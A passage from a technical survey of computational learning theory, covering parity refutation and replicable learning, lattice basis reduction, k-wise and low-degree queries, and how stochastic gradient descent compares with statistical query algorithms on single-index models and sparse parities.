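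Kothari and colleagues solve a different task, refutation. Given random labels, their algorithm produces a proof that no parity agrees with more than a fraction ½ + ε of them, in time 2^O(n/log n). The original algorithm cannot provide such a proof, because the examples it creates may behave quite differently from the ones it started with. The new version adds together every pair of examples within buckets of equal size, so any parity with an advantage ε over guessing on the old examples must have an advantage of order ε² on the new ones. Once every block is zero, the algorithm only has to count the labels.

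### Replicable learning of parities

Gaussian elimination can also be unstable on clean data, because two samples from the same source may determine different parts of the hidden vector. Suppose the last input bit is 1 with probability 1 in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 examples has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no example with that bit set, in which case it gives no information about the last hidden bit. With two such samples, there is about a 47 per cent chance that exactly one determines this bit.

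Under the uniform distribution, two runs of a parity learner give the same parity because any moderately large sample determines the whole vector. Noivirt and colleagues found the first efficient learner that gives the same parity in two runs under every distribution. It treats each example, including its label, as a vector and looks for a subspace that will be the same in both runs.

1. The learner goes through the sample and collects every example that is not a sum of examples already collected. It removes this set and repeats the procedure on the rest until no examples remain.
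2. It counts how many of the sets span each subspace. Every set spans a subspace contained in the previous one, and a subspace that depends on rare examples gets a low count.
3. It discards the subspaces whose count is below a random threshold, which is the same in both runs, and keeps the largest one that remains.
4. It picks a random solution of the equations in this subspace, again with the same random bits in both runs.

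With probability 1 − δ, the counts from two independent samples of size m differ by less than 3√(m·ln(1/δ)) for every subspace at once. This bound is about 5,200 for a million examples and δ = 0.05. If the learner draws the threshold from a much wider range, the threshold rarely falls between the two counts. The subspace covers all but a fraction ε of the examples, so the chosen parity has small error even if it is not the original one. The method requires noiseless labels, since learning parities with constant noise is the hard problem above.

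### Lattice basis reduction

If the data in a hidden-direction problem lie exactly in a few evenly spaced slabs, a learner can find the hidden vector v by using the exact digits of each example, much as Gaussian elimination uses exact bits.

Suppose that v·x is always 1 or −1. In n dimensions, any n + 1 examples satisfy a linear relation c₁x₁ + … + cₙ₊₁xₙ₊₁ = 0, and the learner can calculate its coefficients. Taking the inner product with v gives

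c₁z₁ + … + cₙ₊₁zₙ₊₁ = 0, with zᵢ = v·xᵢ.

The unknown zᵢ are small whole numbers, and arbitrary real numbers rarely sum to zero when multiplied by small whole numbers that are not all zero. For example, the points (0.304, 1.022), (−1.736, 0.052) and (1.248, 0.314) have coefficients −0.61, 1.18 and 1.79. Since −0.61 − 1.18 + 1.79 = 0, z = (1, −1, 1) is a solution. Every whole-number solution that is not a multiple of this one has an entry of absolute value at least 75. Solving v·x₁ = 1 and v·x₂ = −1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8), up to sign.

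With many dimensions, the learner cannot try all the sign patterns, so it uses LLL, an algorithm that Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some vectors. The learner chooses these vectors so that a combination is short only if its whole numbers are small and the relation nearly holds. LLL then finds a short vector in polynomial time.

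*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to solve a clustering problem with n + 1 examples, the fewest possible. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2022) applies it to hidden-direction problems in which the distribution along v is discrete or nearly discrete. For the three slabs at −√3, 0 and √3, the statistical query bound corresponds to nearly n³ examples.

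The data must be almost free of noise. LLL may return a vector about 2^(n/2) times longer than the shortest, so the learner must rule out accidental relations with integer coefficients of that size. For n = 100 there are about 2⁵¹⁵⁰ combinations, and some come within about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ of zero by chance. Relying on the guarantee therefore requires about 1,500 correct decimal places. LLL often does better than its guarantee, but the noise it can tolerate still shrinks exponentially with n, so the method fails on slabs of ordinary thickness.

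### Queries on several examples

Feldman and Ghazi study k-wise queries, in which φ takes k independent examples and the oracle returns the average value of φ to within τ. With k = 2, a learner can estimate how often two draws coincide. With k = 60, φ can run Gaussian elimination on 60 examples of a 50-bit parity and return bit i of the solution. Fifty such queries with tolerance 1/3, one for each bit, are enough to find the hidden vector.

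Smaller values of k help little if the learner knows the input distribution. Feldman and Ghazi show that about 2^(k−1)·k³/τ³ ordinary queries with tolerance τ/(6k) can then replace one k-wise query, up to logarithmic factors. The learner fills k − 1 of the places in φ with examples it generates and asks an ordinary query about the remaining one. It has to guess the labels of the generated examples, and all k − 1 guesses are right with probability 2^(−(k−1)). For k = 10 and τ = 0.1, this takes about 500 million queries. The number of queries stays polynomial as long as k is at most a constant multiple of log n.

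This changes when the distribution is unknown. Take a plane whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p, and let the target be 1 on an unknown line and 0 elsewhere. Any two different positive examples determine the line. Learning this class under every distribution takes a number of pair queries proportional to log p, while with ordinary queries either the number of queries or their precision must grow at least as fast as p^¼. Feldman and Ghazi generalise this to higher dimensions, where k + 1 points determine the target, and get an exponential gap between k-wise and (k + 1)-wise queries for every k.

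Lower bounds for ordinary queries can therefore fail for queries that take several examples at once. The usual bound for DNF formulas relies on parities of log₂ n bits, and a query on (log₂ n)² examples can identify such a parity. With n = 1,024, that is 100 examples. Feldman and Ghazi prove a stronger bound for DNF formulas using random constraint problems instead. For any constant α > 0, a learner whose queries each take n^(1−α) examples still needs at least 2^(n^(1−α)) queries to do noticeably better than guessing.

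### Low-degree polynomial tests

A low-degree test uses a low-degree polynomial in the whole data set to distinguish data with a hidden structure from pure noise. It succeeds if the polynomial's average differs between the two cases by much more than its standard deviation.

Suppose each of m examples is a vector of n standard normal numbers. In the structured case, the same unknown vector v of length 1 is added to every example. The sum of the inner products xᵢ·xⱼ over all pairs of examples is a polynomial of degree 2. Its average is 0 for pure noise and about m²/2 with v, and its standard deviation under pure noise is about m√(n/2). For n = 1,000,000, the average with v is three standard deviations above 0 at about 4,200 examples, which is far too few to estimate v.

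Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*, proved that the two approaches usually give the same predictions. The theorem covers detecting a structure in independent examples, not finding it. It relates the power of low-degree tests to the statistical dimension based on average correlations, with the number of examples m corresponding to t in VSTAT(t).

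A lower bound for low-degree polynomials carries over to queries only if the hidden structure is still detectable after some noise is added, because φ may be a complicated function of one example. Suppose the structured data are strings of 100 bits, uniform except that the number of ones is always even. A single query detects this, but no polynomial of degree below 100 does. If noise flips each bit independently with probability 5 per cent, the average product of the bits, written as 1 and −1, falls from 1 to 0.00003, which leaves the query with almost no advantage.

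The statistical dimension is only a lower bound on what queries need, so the two models can differ. In the example with the hidden vector v, two random directions have a correlation of about 1/√n, so the dimension allows detection with about √n examples, which the polynomial achieves. But each query has to guess a direction, and with polynomially many queries the estimation complexity must be about n, up to a logarithmic factor. The same cause explains why Dudeja and Hsu found n² for n × n × n arrays with a single hidden direction, compared with n^1.5 for low-degree methods.

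Some problems are easy although both models predict that they are hard. Gaussian elimination and lattice reduction, which rely on exact arithmetic, solve problems of this kind. Elimination can still work with a little noise. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) studies how to tell noisy parity labels from random ones when every input has exactly k ones and the noise rate is n^(−δ). With fewer than n^(k/2) examples, low-degree polynomials predict that this task is hard at every noise rate.

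Bangachev's algorithm needs only slightly more than n^(δ + (k−1)(1−δ)) examples for δ between 0 and 1. It chooses n^δ of the positions and keeps the examples with exactly two ones outside them. Each of these examples is an edge between two positions in a graph. Adding up the examples along a short cycle cancels everything outside the chosen positions, and Gaussian elimination cancels the rest. The sum of the labels is then nearly always 0 for a parity, while for random labels it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For n = 10,000, k = 3 and δ = 0.8, this takes about 63,000 examples, ignoring constants, compared with 400,000 for the earlier method and a predicted threshold of a million.

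Bangachev used AI to find the link to a 2009 paper by Noga Alon and Uriel Feige that contains the idea for k = 3. He poses the open problem of finding a way to predict hardness that accounts for the noise rate and does not contradict these algorithms.

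## Stochastic gradient descent and neural networks

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step draws a small batch of examples, averages the gradient of the loss over the batch, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Since the data enter each step only as an average, theorists often treat lower bounds for statistical query algorithms as limits on neural network training. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2017) counted every known variant of SGD among the statistical query algorithms, and *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) states that hardness for statistical queries implies hardness for any gradient-based algorithm. That is correct for a gradient over the whole distribution with some error added, but for a gradient over a batch it depends on the batch size, the numerical precision and the loss.

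### Mini-batch gradients as answers to queries

The population gradient of a network with N parameters takes N statistical queries to estimate, just as in convex problems. A batch of b examples gives estimates of the same N averages, but these differ from an oracle's answers in two ways.

The errors are random, typically up to 1/√b in each coordinate (0.1 for a batch of 100), and unlike an oracle's errors, they average out over many steps. The N estimates also come from the same b examples, so together they can reveal far more about those examples than N separate answers would. With b = 1, the gradient is a function of a single example, and a designer can build the network so that the gradient's coordinates are the bits of that example.

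Limited numerical precision works against this, because rounding can hide one example's contribution to a large batch. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) worked out when this happens. In their model, SGD draws a fresh batch for each step, limits every coordinate of the gradient to the range from −1 to 1, and rounds it to a multiple of ρ, with an error of at most 3ρ/4.

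SGD can simulate any statistical query algorithm at any batch size b. If the algorithm asks q queries with tolerance τ, a precision of ρ = τ/16 is enough. SGD repeats each query on about log(q/δ)/(bτ²) batches to average out the sampling error.

With large batches, SGD can learn nothing that statistical query algorithms cannot. Suppose it takes T steps and bρ² exceeds a constant times log(NT/δ). With high probability, the sampling error in every coordinate at every step is then smaller than the rounding error. The true averages could therefore have produced the same rounded gradients, so a statistical query algorithm with NT queries of tolerance ρ/8 can simulate the run.

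With small batches, there is no such limit. If bρ < 1/8, SGD can simulate any algorithm that learns from random examples, given a network chosen for that algorithm. Gaussian elimination is one such algorithm, so SGD can learn parity functions. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon had proved this for b = 1 in 2020.

For example, let ρ = 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) and suppose a network with a million parameters takes a million steps. SGD can simulate any learner if the batch has fewer than 128 examples. If the unspecified constant is 1 and δ = 0.05, SGD can do no more than a statistical query algorithm when the batch has more than about 32 million examples. It is not known what SGD can do with batch sizes in between.

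### How SGD can learn a parity

The simulation turns gradients into examples.

1. Let φ be a list of queries that are all 0 on examples with label 1. The model f(x) = 1 − ⟨φ(x), w⟩ with w = 0 predicts 1 everywhere, so with squared loss, only examples with label 0 contribute to the gradient. One step of size 1 sets w to the batch average of φ. For queries about examples with label 1, the model starts by predicting 0.
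2. If the queries have values 0 and 1, each average is a multiple of 1/b. A precision finer than 1/(8b) is enough to recover it exactly, so the learner can count how many examples in the batch have any given property.
3. The learner builds an example bit by bit. It counts the examples in the batch that begin with the bits chosen so far, and how many of them have a 1 in each later position. If exactly one example matches, these counts are its remaining bits. If several match, the learner chooses the next bit at random in proportion to the counts and draws a new batch. If none match, it just draws a new batch.
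4. Other parts of the network store the extracted examples and run the learning algorithm on them.

Each extracted example has the same distribution as a fresh draw from D. For a parity on 50 bits, 60 examples almost always determine the hidden subset. Extracting them takes about 1.2 million steps if the simulation may add up to 0.05 to the error. The model has more than 63 million parameters.

Step 3 works only because all the counts come from the same batch. With Yang's honest oracle, which draws new examples for each one-bit query, a learner cannot simulate every sample-based algorithm, even if the averages are exact.

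Gradient descent on one fixed sample of m examples has the same power if ρ < 1/(8m). The opposite result is weaker because later gradients depend on the same data as earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues show that the method stays within statistical queries once mρ² exceeds the order of NT·log(1/ρ), so the required m grows with the number of queries, NT, rather than with its logarithm. They leave open whether gradient descent on a fixed sample can go beyond statistical queries at a constant precision, with a larger network or more steps.

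These results don't explain why deep learning works in practice. Each simulated algorithm needs its own network design, with initial weights that encode the algorithm. Abbe and colleagues write that this "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". They suggest looking for restrictions on networks and their initial weights that rule out such constructions but still allow the networks people use.

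### Single-index models

Theorists often use single-index models to study what ordinary networks can learn. In these models, the input x has n independent standard normal coordinates, and the label y depends on x only through z = w*·x, where w* is a hidden unit vector. With unlimited computing time, about n examples are enough to find w*.

The analysis uses Hermite polynomials, which play the part that parities play for bits. The first few are

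h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

Under the normal distribution, each h_j has an average square of 1, and different ones are uncorrelated. If a learner guesses a unit vector w whose cosine with w* is t, the correlation between h_j(w·x) and h_j(w*·x) is t^j. In 1,000 dimensions, a random guess typically has t ≈ 0.03, so the correlation is about 0.03 for j = 1 and 0.00003 for j = 3.

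The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which E[y·h_j(z)] is not zero. If the label is the cubic polynomial h₃(z), then k = 3, and the label is uncorrelated with any linear or quadratic function of x.

The exponent matters for networks that train with squared loss, because the gradient is

E[(f(x) − y)∇f(x)] = E[f(x)∇f(x)] − E[y∇f(x)].

The label appears only in the second term, which is one correlational query per parameter. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) summarises how many examples this requires. One-pass SGD, which uses each example once, needs about n^(k−1) examples when k is at least 3, because the average gradient pulls w towards w* with a strength of order t^(k−1). For the cubic label and n = 1,000, this strength is about 0.001 at a random starting point, and detecting an average that small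 under noise of constant size takes about a million examples.

Smoothing the loss by averaging it over vectors around w reduces this to n^(k/2), or about 32,000 for the cubic label. No correlational learner can do much better with polynomially many queries. Two random directions w and w′ have a cosine of about 1/√n, so their labels have a correlation of about n^(−k/2), and the SQ dimension argument gives a tolerance of about n^(−k/4).

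Part of the algorithm of Damian and colleagues shows how a learner can avoid the weak signal at a random starting point. For the cubic label, it averages the vector

y(|x|² − n − 2)x

over the data. The expected value of this vector is √6·w*, so it points in the right direction, but the factor |x|² − n makes it very noisy. With n = 1,000 and 32,000 examples, the sample average has a cosine of about 0.3 with w*. That is ten times better than a random guess, and further steps can improve on it.

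### Transforming the label

General queries can apply any function to the label, which can make the problem much easier. The cubic label h₃(z) is above 2/√6 ≈ 0.82 only if z > 2, and below −0.82 only if z < −2. Let T(y) be 1 in the first case, −1 in the second and 0 otherwise. Then E[T(y)x] = 0.108·w*, while E[yx] = 0. The average of T(y)x over about 17n examples has a cosine of about 0.9 with w*.

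Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent g as the smallest j ≥ 1 for which the average of h_j(z) among examples with the same label is nonzero for some labels. Equivalently, g is the smallest information exponent obtainable by transforming the label. It is never larger than k, and for the cubic label it is 1.

They prove that a learner with polynomially many statistical queries needs an estimation complexity of order n^(g/2), and give an efficient algorithm that succeeds with about n^max(1, g/2) examples. The table compares the methods for four kinds of label, omitting constants and logarithms. In the last row, ξ is standard normal noise independent of x.

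| Label | k | g | One-pass SGD | Smoothed SGD | Best SQ method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₃(z) | 3 | 1 | n² | n^1.5 | n |
| h₄(z) | 4 | 2 | n³ | n² | n |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | n³ | n² | n² |
| zξ | none | 2 | fails | fails | n |

In the last row, the label averages 0 at every input, so correlational queries give no information. The squared label averages z², which a quadratic query can detect.

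The label z²e^(−z²) is hard for every statistical query method. Each possible value below the maximum occurs at one value of z² below 1 and one above 1. When these two values of z² are weighted by how often they occur, their contributions to the average of z² − 1 cancel, so no function of the label is correlated with h₂(z). No function of the label is correlated with odd polynomials in z either, because the label is an even function of z.

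This does not happen with polynomials. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), every polynomial label has g = 2 if it is an even function and g = 1 otherwise, whatever its degree. Damian and colleagues also construct smooth functions with any given generative exponent.

In 2025 Alex Damian, Jason Lee and Joan Bruna extended the exponent to labels that depend on several hidden directions. A learner can find these directions in stages, and the hardest stage determines how many examples it needs. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz give the example y = s₁ + s₁s₂s₃, where each s is the sign of the input along a different hidden direction. The learner can find s₁ from the first term with about n examples, multiply the label by s₁ to get 1 + s₂s₃, and then find the other two directions with about n more. Finding all three directions at once from the product would take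 about n^1.5 examples.

### Changing the loss or reusing a batch

The choice of loss can transform the label, so training does not need a separate step to do it. The absolute error |f(x) − y| has gradient sign(f(x) − y)·∇f(x), so the label goes through a sign function. If the label is h₃(z) and the network's output is close to 0, the relevant average is E[sign(y)x] = −0.44·w*. With squared loss, the corresponding average E[yx] is zero.

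Using the same batch twice also works. Consider one neuron with output a(w·x) and the correlation loss −y·a(w·x).

1. A step of size s on the example (x, y) adds s·y·a′(w·x)·x to w, where a′ is the slope of a.
2. This changes w·x by c·y, where c = s·a′(w·x)·|x|². Since |x|² is about n, a step size of order 1/n is enough to make c a constant.
3. The second gradient on the same example is −y·a′(w·x + c·y)·x, which is no longer linear in the label. Expanding it in powers of c gives terms in y, y², y³ and so on.

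For the cubic label, the first useful term is y³, because E[yx] and E[y²x] are both zero while E[y³x] = 22·w*. A fresh example would not have this effect, because the change in w depends on the old example's label.

*Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) identifies changing the loss and reusing samples as two ways to lower the complexity from the level set by k to the level set by g. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proves that a two-layer network trained with SGD can achieve this. The exponent of n in its sample size and running time depends on g, not k.

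Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) made the effect of the loss precise in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*. A differentiable learning query is the derivative of a given loss with respect to one parameter of any model the learner chooses. They study labels that depend on only a few of the n input coordinates, and the learner has to find those coordinates.

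A set of relevant coordinates is detectable if an allowed function of the label y correlates with a product of mean-zero functions, one for each coordinate in the set. Correlational queries allow only y itself, general queries allow any function of y, and a differentiable loss allows its derivatives at each possible prediction. An adaptive learner can find the coordinates in stages, one detectable set after another. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates it must find in one stage, when the order is chosen to make that number as small as possible. Joshi and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable q/τ² is of order n^leap.

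The label y = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, where the bits have values 1 and −1, shows the difference. No single bit is correlated with y, so a correlational learner must find two bits at once, and its leap is 2. If a model predicts 2 everywhere, its absolute-loss gradient contains sign(2 − y). Since y is 3 when all three bits are 1 and at most 1 otherwise, this sign has a correlation of −¼ with each of the three bits and 0 with all the others, so the leap is 1. For n = 1,000, q/τ² falls from about a million to about a thousand, ignoring constants.

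With squared loss, differentiable queries are exactly as powerful as correlational ones, and with absolute loss they are as powerful as general statistical queries. The gap between correlational and general queries can be large, since for some labels with P relevant coordinates, the leap is P − 1 for correlational queries and 1 for general ones.

Choosing queries adaptively can also reduce q/τ². For the label x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, an adaptive correlational learner can find the bits one at a time, with q/τ² of order n. A learner that fixes all its queries in advance has to find x₃ through the product of three bits, which requires q/τ² of order n³.

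These results use queries with adversarial errors, but Joshi and colleagues also connect them to actual training. For a wide two-layer network and uniform bits, one-pass SGD learns the label with a number of examples proportional to n if the leap for its loss is 1. If the leap is larger, training stays stuck near a saddle point for that many examples. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) had a similar lower bound for squared loss, and notes that adding noise to the gradients turns gradient descent on the population loss into a correlational method.

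### Sparse parities

Transforming labels that are only 1 or −1 cannot help, because every function of such a label y has the form a + by for constants a and b. Correlational and general queries therefore have the same leap. The standard hard case is the k-sparse parity, in which the hidden subset has k of the n bits. No smaller set of bits has any correlation with the label, so the leap is k and q/τ² is of order n^k. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) uses an older form of this bound, which requires either the number of queries or 1/τ to be at least half the cube root of the number of possible subsets. This minimum is 32 million when k = 10 and n = 1,000.

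Yiwen Kou, Zixiang Chen, Quanquan Gu and Sham Kakade reach the bound in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) by training a two-layer network with sign SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Their method needs about n^(k−1) examples and a number of neurons exponential in k but independent of n. Each example updates n weights per neuron, so the total work is about n^k, in line with the statistical query bound. For k = 3 and n = 1,000, the method needs a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, while Gaussian elimination would need slightly more than 1,000.

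### When the query model mispredicts SGD

Such agreement doesn't prove that statistical query bounds apply to SGD in general. Barzilai and Shamir argue that the connection is only heuristic, because the noise in SGD comes from the data and is not adversarial. In their example, the label copies one of n uniform bits, and the oracle with Euclidean errors predicts polynomial instead of logarithmic complexity.

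The prediction is also wrong for a real training method. Barzilai and Shamir cite Ehsan Amid and Manfred Warmuth's theorem that SGD with squared loss finds the right bit in O(log n) steps on a sparsely connected two-layer network. A VSTAT-style oracle, whose error shrinks when the query vector is usually short, does not correct the prediction, because the natural query yx/√n always has length 1.

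One possible reply is that the problem comes from the choice of oracle, since n scalar queries of tolerance 0.4 do identify the bit. The mini-batch model of Abbe and colleagues supports this reply, because it answers many scalar queries from a single batch and measures the error in each coordinate separately, so a batch of order log n samples is enough.

The number of queries must still be polynomial in n. By the same counting argument as for parities, a scalar query of tolerance 0.4 can distinguish at most 6 of the possible bits from random labels, so n = 1,000 requires at least 160 queries. SGD can meet this requirement because each gradient of a linear model with 1,000 weights contains 1,000 such queries. The queries therefore do not each need a separate training step or batch of data.

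The reply works for this example, but the Euclidean oracle still describes what happens when a network uses the whole gradient at once. Suppose a linear model starts at zero and takes one gradient step on 20 examples. The weight of the right bit is larger than all the others, except with probability about 0.001. But the other 999 weights are random, each of size about 0.22, and together they add noise of size 7 to a signal of size 1. The model therefore predicts the label correctly only about 56 per cent of the time, and it needs about 1,000 examples to reach 84 per cent. A learner that uses only the largest weight avoids this noise.

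The reply also does not cover estimating matrix means or searching for planted directions in noisy matrices, where the lower bounds already apply to ordinary scalar queries.

### A lower bound for SGD itself

Barzilai and Shamir therefore prove lower bounds for SGD directly, without an oracle. They consider any model that first multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, such as a deep network or a transformer. The label depends on x only through a few hidden directions, and every step uses one fresh example.

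The proof compares training with a random walk. For a single neuron, each step adds a multiple of the current input x to the weight vector w. If these multiples did not depend on the hidden direction, w would be a sum of random vectors, and its cosine with the hidden direction would stay at about 1/√n. The multiples actually depend on the labels and on all earlier steps, but Barzilai and Shamir show that w still behaves much like a random walk as long as the population gradient is tiny compared with the noise.

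The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The inputs have mean zero, no heavy tails and nearly constant length. Normal inputs and uniform ±1 bits both qualify.
- The initial weights in W are independent and random, with variance 1/n.
- The step size is at most of order 1/√n.
- The gradient with respect to Wx is bounded, and its largest possible squared size is not much greater than its average squared size in any direction. They call this ratio the gradient condition number.

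The fourth assumption rules out training in which a few rare examples do most of the work.

Suppose the population gradient has length at most ψ(r) when the cosine between the learned and hidden directions is r. Then the cosine stays on the order of 1/√n for about 1/ψ(1/√n)² steps. For a label with information exponent k, ψ(r) is of order r^(k−1), and SGD with the correlation loss needs about n^(k−1) examples when k is at least 2. This matches the earlier result by Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath, which required much smaller steps and kept the weight vector on a sphere.

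The second application is to the label sin(u·x), where u is a hidden vector of length √n. This label oscillates so quickly that it has almost no correlation with any smooth function of x. For n = 100, its correlation with the input along the hidden direction is 10·e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²¹. Barzilai and Shamir prove that SGD on a two-layer network of polynomial width, with normal inputs and step size at most 1/n, makes essentially no progress for e^(n^(1/3)) steps. For n = 1,000,000, that is more than 10⁴³ steps. Earlier bounds for this label assumed adversarial errors in the gradient.

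The concrete bounds cover only the correlation loss. Transforming the labels or reusing a batch can still make learning more efficient, as it does for the cubic label. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the gradient condition number stays bounded for two-layer networks, but for deeper networks they assume it, and they also need n to be much larger than the width.

The bounds do not contradict the result that SGD learns parities on a specially built network. At some point in that network's training, the gradients of certain neurons vanish, so the gradient condition number becomes infinite and the theorem does not apply. It is an open question whether this happens only in such artificial networks.
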